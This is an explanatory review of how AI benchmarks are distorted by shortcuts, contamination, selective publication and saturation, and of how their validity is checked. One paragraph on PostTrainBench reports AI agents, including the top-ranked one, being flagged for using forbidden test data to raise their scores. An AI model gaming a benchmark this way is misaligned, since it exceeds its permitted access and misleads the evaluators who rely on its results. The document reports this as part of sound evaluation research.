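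A model that answers a visual question without the image may be using general knowledge or patterns specific to the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates these two explanations. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, MMMU-Pro's predecessor, without the image. Training a small text-only model on some of MMMU's questions hardly improved its score on the others, so GPT-4o was probably using general knowledge. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, the same training raised the small model's score by 17.9 points. One pattern it could learn there is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2.

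General knowledge can distort a ranking even if nobody trains for the test. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one multimodal model on MMMU and found that using a larger language model raised the score more than providing the images did. One model may therefore outscore another on such a benchmark because it knows more facts, although the test is supposed to measure understanding of images.

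Removing the multiple-choice options also changes rankings. In answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that this method agreed closely with a rule-based check of written answers (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while multiple-choice results agreed poorly with it (0.26). On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, answer matching raised several small commercial models in the ranking and lowered some open-weight models. It cost no more to run than multiple choice, but more than half the questions had to be removed because they made no sense without options or had several correct answers.

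Designers can write visual tasks that a model rarely solves without seeing the image. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which has 522 visual tasks with written answers, a model scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them. Without the images, it solved only 4 tasks on all three attempts, and many of its other correct answers were lucky guesses between two possibilities.

### Distillation on PostTrainBench

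Agent benchmarks can have shortcuts too. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, one benchmark to improve it on, web access, and ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The tests combined four base models with seven benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in March 2026 with an average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained.

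Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% just by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50% would probably require reinforcement learning, new methods, or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Goel reports that the two best agents at the time of writing, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, usually used distillation. An agent's score then depends largely on whether it finds the most recent strong model whose worked solutions are online.

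Distillation is a normal way to improve a small model, so it is a fair strategy if the benchmark is meant to test practical engineering. Goel objects to reading the scores as progress towards AI that improves itself, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. The strategy can also distort comparisons over time, since an unchanged agent may score higher once better solutions appear online. Comparing agents with and without access to stronger models' outputs would show how much the ranking depends on that access.

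Scores have continued to rise. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that, for one base model, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% and one using Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. Much of the difference between the two agents came from a test of calling software functions, on which the GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 93.5% and the Claude Opus 4.8 agent scored 47.0%. Rank and colleagues had already found that this test dominated the ranking and that scores on it varied widely between runs.

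Some agents also broke the rules. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the runs of newly added agents, and it raised 23 flags for use of forbidden test data across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first, received 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem better at finding such exploits, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and received no flags. A flagged run receives the untrained model's score, so the ranking depends on an auditor that can miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules.

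### Training on look-alike tasks

By November 2026, developers were building training material for this kind of benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates many post-training tasks for agents to learn from. Agents trained on these tasks may learn a general skill or only what the benchmark rewards. To find out, researchers can check whether the gains carry over to other tests of the same skill.

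Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran this check with "semantic duplicates", training examples that require the same solution as a test item but are worded differently. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half whose duplicates the model had not seen. It didn't rise on a related set of detective puzzles. Training on non-duplicate texts about similar topics barely changed the MuSR score.

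In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimate for real training data, about 4 in every 10,000 examples. Scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points for Olmo 3 and two generations of Qwen models. Developers' usual filters would not prevent this, because they look for matching text. The best published filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates the team had found for a set of competitive programming problems.

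A search of Olmo 3's training data found no duplicates of MuSR items, so the result doesn't mean that its published MuSR score is 10 points too high. Duplicates of programming problems were common, with at least one for every item in the beginner-level set MBPP. The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, where a small improvement in reasoning might not show. By contrast, FrontierMat's adapted model also improved on two other materials benchmarks.

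Brown and colleagues found that training a model on questions resembling a benchmark's can raise its score mainly through shortcuts. They trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates, and its score rose by 20.4 points. Without the video, the score still rose by 18.8 points, so most of the apparent gain in spatial understanding did not depend on the video.

### Publishing the best of many versions

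Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could see the ratings of their private versions and decide which model to release.

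Choosing the highest of several noisy ratings overstates the winner's quality, even when all versions are equally good. The table shows how far the highest rating is expected to exceed the true one in that case. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors, evenly matched opponents and a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes. On that scale, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

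| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which has models on the Arena leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to it. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point difference is about what chance produces at that number of votes. But a developer that publishes only the higher rating still gains several places.

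The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of ratings was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. A 100-point gain from 10 versions would require a standard deviation of 65 points in the ratings, about six times the standard error at 1,000 votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences between the versions.

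In general, if the versions' true ratings have variance $\tau^2$ and the sampling error has variance $s^2$, the share of the winner's expected lead that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

With equal variances, half the winner's lead over the average version is real. Arena considers this part a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model, though "best" here means preferred by Arena's voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

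Selective publication can distort the ranking because only developers that test many versions benefit. New votes can correct the part of the gain that comes from luck. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several private versions, but marks a released model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes remain in the average, an equal number of new ones halves the excess due to luck, while using only the new votes would remove it at once. The same applies to other benchmarks when a developer runs many versions and reports the best score, but the rerun must also use new questions.

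### Refreshed items

LiveBench, launched in 2024, regularly adds questions based on recent material so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. This protects the ranking only if the questions are newer than the training data of every model compared. Otherwise, the most recently trained model may have seen questions that older models have not. All models also need to be tested on the same version, since a new set may be harder or easier than the last.

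The questions must be new in substance. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that tried twenty ways of updating five test sets on ten models. No method that kept a question's meaning made the tests significantly more resistant to contamination across all five. The evidence for new problems is better. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test items and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three succeeded less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. This suggests less memorisation, but the experiment did not test whether the new problems rank models more accurately.

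### A private set paired with a public one

A benchmark's owner can also publish some items and keep a matching set private. If a model does much better on the public set, it has probably memorised some of it. GSM1k was the private match for GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025 or once three unrelated open models had reached 95%. To test models that run only on their makers' servers, they had to send the questions to those companies, so they held back some extra problems in case of a leak.

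The two sets need many items to detect small leaks. With about 1,200 items in each set and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so GSM1k could easily reveal an 8-point drop. With 200 items in each set and scores near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, and a leak would have to raise scores by about 14 points for the owner to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A 3-point leak could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, and the owner would usually miss it. The owner can avoid this problem by ranking models on the private set alone, although scores on a small private set also have large sampling errors.

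A private set protects the scores and the ranking from memorised items, but it does little against look-alike training. In Spiesberger's main MuSR experiment, scores rose equally on the two halves of the benchmark, so comparing them would not have revealed the training. In a more extreme example, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

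Keeping test items private also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their process. Publishing retired items, as Zhang and colleagues planned to do, at least lets outsiders check them later.

### Generated tasks

A program can generate a new version of a problem for each test, for example by changing its numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that this prevents a model from being tested on the same version twice but covers only a small part of the possible problems. It also makes it easy to train on similar problems, since anyone who has the program, or can imitate it, can produce unlimited practice material. The 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates are an example. Generating new versions therefore protects against memorised answers, but the ranking of models stays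 reliable only if no developer trains on similar problems or all benefit equally from doing so.

### Trying to raise the score before release

Goel's advice to optimise against a benchmark before releasing it has some experimental support. Brown and colleagues divide a test into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them and score it on the fifth, repeating this until every question has a score. This takes 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. The method finds patterns that an ordinary test without images misses. An untrained model scored about 25% without images on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

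Brown and colleagues then used answer statistics to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The video model trained on look-alike questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video, and from 57.1% to 48.7% with video. The gap between its two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged. The gap grew substantially for only two models, the two that had scored highest without video. Pruning therefore reduced an advantage that some models had over others, which improves the ranking as well as the absolute scores.

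This pruning left 2,362 questions and changed what the benchmark covers, because it removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Rewriting questions or varying their answers would preserve more of the original test. On MMMU, removing the 100 most suspicious questions had no more effect than removing 100 at random. Models answer those questions from general knowledge, so a designer has to write questions whose answers depend on the particular image.

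## Leaderboard records: when benchmarks stop separating the best models

Leaderboards and developers' published scores give some evidence of how often the benchmarks that developers report stop separating the best models. Experiments show how memorised answers and shortcuts can distort a ranking, but not how often this loss of separation happens. The broadest recent study of these records is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and colleagues, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026), which measured saturation in 60 benchmarks and looked for properties associated with it.

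They started from 61 technical reports and model cards that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, which together used 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. Benchmarks found in the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of them. They added others to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. The newest of the final 60 was a month old and the oldest more than nine years. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its release date, size, answer format, authorship and known faults.

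### The saturation index

The study's measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the size of the chance error. Let $s_1$ and $s_5$ be those two scores, as fractions, on a test of $n$ items. The ordinary standard error of their difference divides by $n$. Akhtar and colleagues divide by a smaller "effective" size, $n^\alpha$, with α normally set to 0.5:

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

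The gap in units of this standard error, and the index, are then

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the five best models are tied, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Values below 0.01 count as very low saturation, values up to 0.3 as low, up to 0.7 as moderate, up to 0.9 as high, and anything above that as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on 1,000 items. Their variances, 0.0736 and 0.1056, sum to 0.1792. The effective size is the square root of 1,000, about 32, so the standard error is 7.5 points. The 4-point gap is 0.53 standard errors, and the index is about 0.75, which is high. With α set to 1, which gives the ordinary formula, the standard error is 1.3 points, the gap is 3 standard errors, and the index is about 0.0001, which is very low.

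| Items, with scores of 92% and 88% | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.41 | practically 0 |

Setting α to 0.5 is a compromise. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would make the largest look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Items that share a source justify a larger standard error than the ordinary formula gives, but not as large as an α of 0.5 gives. On the reading test DROP, Miller's correction tripled the standard error, whereas an α of 0.5 multiplies it by ten.

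The ordinary formula can understate saturation here, because the gap between first and fifth is the widest among the five models, and chance alone makes it fairly wide. If five models were equally able and had independent errors, the first and last would be 1.6 ordinary standard errors apart on average. At α = 1, that gap gives an index of about 0.07, or "low saturation", even though the test cannot separate the models at all.

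### What went with saturation

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues had six hypotheses about which benchmarks would take longer to saturate.

| Expected to resist saturation | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test data | 4 private, 56 public | No detectable difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but also younger (33 months on average, against 49) |
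| Human authorship | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-written ones less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones too new to judge |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No detectable difference |
| Youth and limited use | All 60 | Weak trend with age; none with use once age is accounted for |
| No fixed templates | 46 without, 14 with | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |

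The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference is not statistically significant. Its standard error would be about 15 points if the study's three age groups were about equal in size. A regression on many properties at once fitted the index closely (R² = 0.88), and age and test size had the most consistent effects. But a close fit is easy to get with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that the regression would predict saturation well in new benchmarks.

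The result for expert authorship is more useful to a designer but hard to interpret. Experts tend to write harder questions, and their difficulty may be delaying saturation. If so, a benchmark of easy questions by experts might do no better than a crowdsourced one. Benchmarks with documented faults were also more saturated than others, but they were about 20 months older, so people have had more time to find their faults.

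### How much the findings can bear

The comparison of private and public benchmarks included only four private ones, too few to show a statistically significant difference. Even if none of the four had been saturated and all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such small groups, would have given a *p*-value of 0.11. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list the protective effect of private test sets as a myth, which is a stronger conclusion than four cases can support. The comparison of answer formats has larger groups, with about 30 benchmarks in each, but it could still easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points in the share saturated.

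The effect of test size is partly built into the index. In the table of invented scores above, a hundredfold increase in items moves the benchmark from very high to moderate saturation at α = 0.5, even though no model's score changes. A fair test would compare the gaps between top scores on larger and smaller benchmarks. Designers still have good reason to write more items, but that reason is sampling statistics, not this correlation.

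The bands also depend heavily on α. When Akhtar and colleagues changed it from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues describe five cases in detail, and the last column below shows how using the ordinary standard error would affect each.

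| Benchmark | Items | Gap from first to fifth | Index at α = 0.5 | Index at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

The study cites LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its owners keep refreshing, as evidence that refreshed benchmarks can saturate too. Yet the top model on LiveCodeBench was 2.9 ordinary standard errors ahead of the fifth, a larger gap than chance would usually produce between the highest and lowest scores of five equally capable models. The claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" therefore depends on how the index is set, and the study's ranking of benchmarks is more reliable.

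The index also can't distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so every leaderboard is at its ceiling by definition. LiveBench's best models, for example, were practically tied at about 79%, which is probably stagnation by the study's own definition. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore separate the best models again, as ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, did according to Akhtar and colleagues.

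Finally, the scores come from leaderboards that many developers update late or not at all. If a frontier model is missing, a weaker one takes fifth place, which usually widens the gap and makes the benchmark seem better at separating the top models. Developers also choose which results to publish, and leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different set-ups. The annotations also contain errors. One lists GPQA Diamond with 564 questions when it has 198, although correcting this leaves the benchmark in the same band.

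### Private benchmarks and open models

*How far behind are open models* provides better observational evidence on private data, although it doesn't study saturation. It measures how long open models, whose weights can be downloaded, take to match closed ones on 8 private and 9 public benchmarks. On most of them, it sets a threshold at every 5 points and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. DeepSeek R1, for example, passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. In 2026, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on the private ones.

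One would expect this if developers of open models train more on public test items or similar tasks, but there are other possible reasons. The private benchmarks cover different skills, and include all three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, where the gap was largest. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. Some of the private benchmarks are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed developers' servers during testing. Either could inflate the closed models' lead.

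The two studies are compatible. A private benchmark will saturate as quickly as a public one if models are really getting better at its tasks, so there is little reason to expect secrecy to make it last much longer. But secrecy may keep the ranking of models, and the gaps between them, more accurate until the benchmark saturates.

### How long benchmarks last

Akhtar and colleagues looked at benchmarks of different ages at a single point in time, which is a poor way to learn how long a benchmark lasts. An earlier paper, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), tracked results over time, collecting them for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so many benchmarks fell out of use, or never came into use, before anyone could saturate them.

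Of 1,079 curves of best scores from 654 benchmarks with longer records, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat for a long time before jumping. The curves don't show whether a flat stretch was due to a ceiling, a hard problem or a lack of interest. Still, more than a fifth had the late jump, which is a reason not to abandon a benchmark merely because scores have stopped moving. These records predate modern chatbots, and progress has been much faster since.

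More recent studies use different criteria for when a benchmark is saturated. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy and finds that at least one model family has passed it on nearly all benchmarks released before 2025. The rule is simple to apply but doesn't measure how well a benchmark separates models. LiveBench would have counted as unsaturated with its leaders tied at 79%, while a test on which the best models scored 81% and 95% would count as saturated.

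The most detailed record from late 2026, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026), places 44 robot-control models and the tasks of four simulated benchmarks on one scale, much as Epoch AI's index does for language models. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the best model has at least an even chance of success on 90% of the tasks. One part of the SimplerEnv benchmark took 7 months to saturate and another took 21. LIBERO took at most 12. On RoboTwin 2.0, the tasks in tidy scenes were saturated on the day of release, and those in randomised scenes took 16 months.

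The randomised RoboTwin tasks had the kind of late jump that Ott and colleagues describe. The best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. The tasks therefore counted as saturated under the rule with 24 points of headroom left. In item response theory, tasks are also most informative when a model has an even chance of solving them, so a benchmark can meet this definition of saturation and still separate the best models well. The rule is more useful as an early warning for anyone who needs a year to build the next benchmark.

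It also gives a simple way to forecast. If 90% of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty below $D_{90}$, the best model has capability $C$, and the best capability rises by $v$ a year, the time left in years is

$$\frac{D_{90}-C}{v}$$

Yang and colleagues estimate that $v$ was about 70 points a year until June 2026 and about 730 after it, on a scale like that of chess ratings. The same margin of difficulty therefore lasts about a tenth as long. At the new pace, RoboDojo, the only one of the four benchmarks not yet saturated, would last until around September 2027, 14 months after its release. It may saturate sooner, because the forecast leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says scored 65% on RoboDojo in November. The best model in the analysis scored 42%.

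*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, distinguishes between how long scores stay in the intended band and how long the benchmark can separate models. Its builders chose items so that models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on the leaderboard were inside that band, and the best scored 91.6%. The builders put the band's lifetime at about six weeks, but argue that the benchmark will separate models for much longer because scores still run from 0 to 91.6%. However, that range covers all the models, so it doesn't show whether the test can still rank the eight that had already scored above 85%.

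Broader estimates of how long benchmarks last vary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests meant to last for years as saturating in months, and notes a gain of 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time at one to three years. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats whether lifetimes are getting shorter as an open question, since answering it would require a definition fixed in advance, dated scores and estimates of their error. Kaliaperumal's rough figures for GLUE, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified show no steady decline. Any estimate of lifetimes must also include benchmarks that have not yet saturated, because an average over only the saturated ones leaves out the most durable and comes out too short.

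### When saturation is good news

High scores on a sound test may simply mean that models can do the task. GSM8K could no longer rank the best models of 2024, but they scored about as well on GSM1k, which confirmed that they could solve school mathematics problems.

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, goes further in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. He thinks even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release can be worth having, because it puts a number on abilities that people had only a vague impression of. He is right when people were unsure beforehand how well models would do. But such a benchmark doesn't help someone choose between two leading models, and building it would be an expensive way to learn something that a day of trying the tasks on models by hand would have revealed. Burnham recommends such a trial before building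 anything large.

Saturation is misleading when the test is faulty or too coarse. An average near the ceiling can hide a skill that models still lack if only a few items test it, which is one reason Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting scores by subskill. They consider saturation worst on benchmarks with known validity problems, where a high score makes an open question about AI's abilities look settled. Regulations that name a fixed list of benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this problem, since officials usually can't revise the list as fast as models improve.

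### Rules for retiring a benchmark

Some indexes retire benchmarks automatically. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) weights each benchmark by how well it separates frontier models, multiplied by its coverage and recency. Once the models' scores converge, the weight approaches zero and the benchmark stops affecting the overall score, however popular it is. Its old results stay on record, so it can still count in comparisons of the models it once separated.

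*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up separation, remaining headroom and use by capable models, with roughly equal weights. Among 158 benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam ranked first and GSM8K 140th. A drawback of adding, when deciding which benchmarks to retire, is that wide use can make up for lost headroom. AIME 2025 had very little headroom but still ranked 16th, with almost half of its index score coming from wide use.

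Their measure of separation also ignores the number of items. It counts two models as separated if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range of scores on that benchmark. HumanEval, with only four models, got a perfect result on this measure. On its 164 problems, 2% of the range is less than one problem, so any two models with different scores counted as separated.

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) treat retirement as a decision for people to make and explain, and they deliberately set no numerical thresholds. Their seven criteria include saturation, contamination, a high rate of wrong answers in the key, and tasks that no longer matter. Retirement can be full or partial. In a partial retirement, the owner repairs or removes the faulty part and gives the benchmark a new version number. They say the owner should publish the reasons, explain how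 to interpret older scores, and notify users. Since owners and developers both have reasons to keep a flattering benchmark in use, they would also let outside bodies such as regulators retire one, with a right of appeal.

The retirement of SWE-bench Verified shows why a benchmark's owner must look at the tasks before deciding what a plateau means. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. A model that solved every task properly could still have lost points on all of these flawed tasks, which number about 82 of the 500, or 16%. Scores near 81% were therefore already close to the limit for legitimate solutions, and the later rise to 97% is hard to attribute to better programming alone.

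A workable rule could combine these ideas, and the benchmark's owner should write it down before launch, when no results depend on it yet. The rule would specify the smallest gap worth detecting and which models to compare, such as the best one from each of five developers. At fixed intervals, the owner would run all the models in the same harness and compare each pair item by item. Finding no difference would count as evidence of saturation only if the test could have detected one. On 500 items, with two models that disagree on 4% of them, the smallest gap that a paired test can reliably detect is about 2.5 points. If the owner cares about 1-point gaps, that test had too few items from the start, and "saturated" would be the wrong reason to retire it.

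If no pair of models differs, the owner would audit the items that the models still fail. If those items are faulty, the owner should repair them and release a new version. If the items are sound and scores are well below the ceiling, the results suggest that progress has stalled, and the benchmark should stay in use. The owner should stop using the benchmark to rank frontier models only when the items are sound and few failures remain. It may still separate smaller or older models, so the owner should list in the notice the comparisons it is still good for.

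## Validity studies: whether a gap in scores reflects the ability named

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, and adding more items to a benchmark does not establish it. If model A beats model B by ten points on a reasoning benchmark, A may still reason no better than B, even when the items are sound and unseen and the gap is far too large to be chance. A may know more facts, follow the required answer format more reliably or run in a better harness, or its developer may have concentrated on this type of task.

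### Convergent and discriminant validity

Two checks from psychology need only the rankings that different tests produce. A test has convergent validity if it ranks models similarly to other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if its rankings agree less with those from tests of other abilities. In this invented example, two new benchmarks, P and Q, are both meant to measure planning.

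| Model | Rank on an established planning test | Rank on a test of factual recall | Rank on P | Rank on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *m* is the number of models, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

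P ranks the five models in the same order as the planning test except that A and B are swapped, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 0.9. Its correlation with the recall test is 0.5. Q correlates 0.5 with the planning test and 0.9 with the recall test, which suggests that Q mostly measures factual recall. If both benchmarks space the five models ten points apart, any measure of separation will be the same for both.

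### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Real AI benchmarks rarely have an established test to compare with, and their builders often describe the ability they test only vaguely. Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks, then labelled each benchmark with one of eleven concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias.

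Two screens removed benchmarks with unreliable rankings. The first dropped four on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range. The second compared results with those of HELM, an older benchmark collection, and dropped four free-text benchmarks on which three shared models ranked differently in HELM. Three models are very few for such a check, but the models' outputs confirmed the problem. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the instructions specified a one-word answer, although 52 of the 1,000 items needed two words. 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

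Desai and colleagues first checked the remaining 48 benchmarks for convergence, meaning whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks were fairly consistent, but safety benchmarks often were not, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. Low agreement doesn't prove that those safety benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" covers several different things.

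The second analysis, of discrimination, matters more for capability benchmarks. Leaving out summarization, two capability benchmarks with different labels agreed as closely as two with the same label, to within 0.01. Similarly, one ability score per model predicted held-out answers to individual items on a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark nearly as well as two separate scores did. The method can detect a strong difference, since benchmarks of refusing harmful requests and benchmarks of wrongly refusing harmless ones tended to rank models in opposite orders (a correlation of −0.42).

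The set-up may have made reasoning harder to distinguish from knowledge. On multiple-choice tests, including a law-school admission test labelled as reasoning, models had to reply with only a letter, at first within five tokens. Most models could not work through a problem before answering, and the results might differ if they could.

The third analysis looked at benchmark design. Scores for race bias and gender bias from a single benchmark agreed far better than gender-bias scores from two different benchmarks. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept, especially when a language model did the grading. However, only the refusal benchmarks in this comparison used a model as grader, so the effect of the grader is hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal.

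Desai and colleagues also examined individual benchmarks, including BBQ. One type of BBQ question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A more capable model can therefore outscore a less capable one without being less prejudiced. Of the bias benchmarks in the study, BBQ was nevertheless the only one that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

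The main findings held separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The data are public, so someone building a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

### How builders justify their benchmarks

Few benchmark builders do anything like this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an automatic filter reduced 46,114 articles to 522. Then 29 experts made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

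Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which developers now report.

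Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to builders:

1. Define the ability precisely and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score.
3. Choose items that represent the full range of tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Test for contamination and hold some items back.
6. Report uncertainty and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
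8. Argue explicitly that the tasks and the scoring rule capture the ability.

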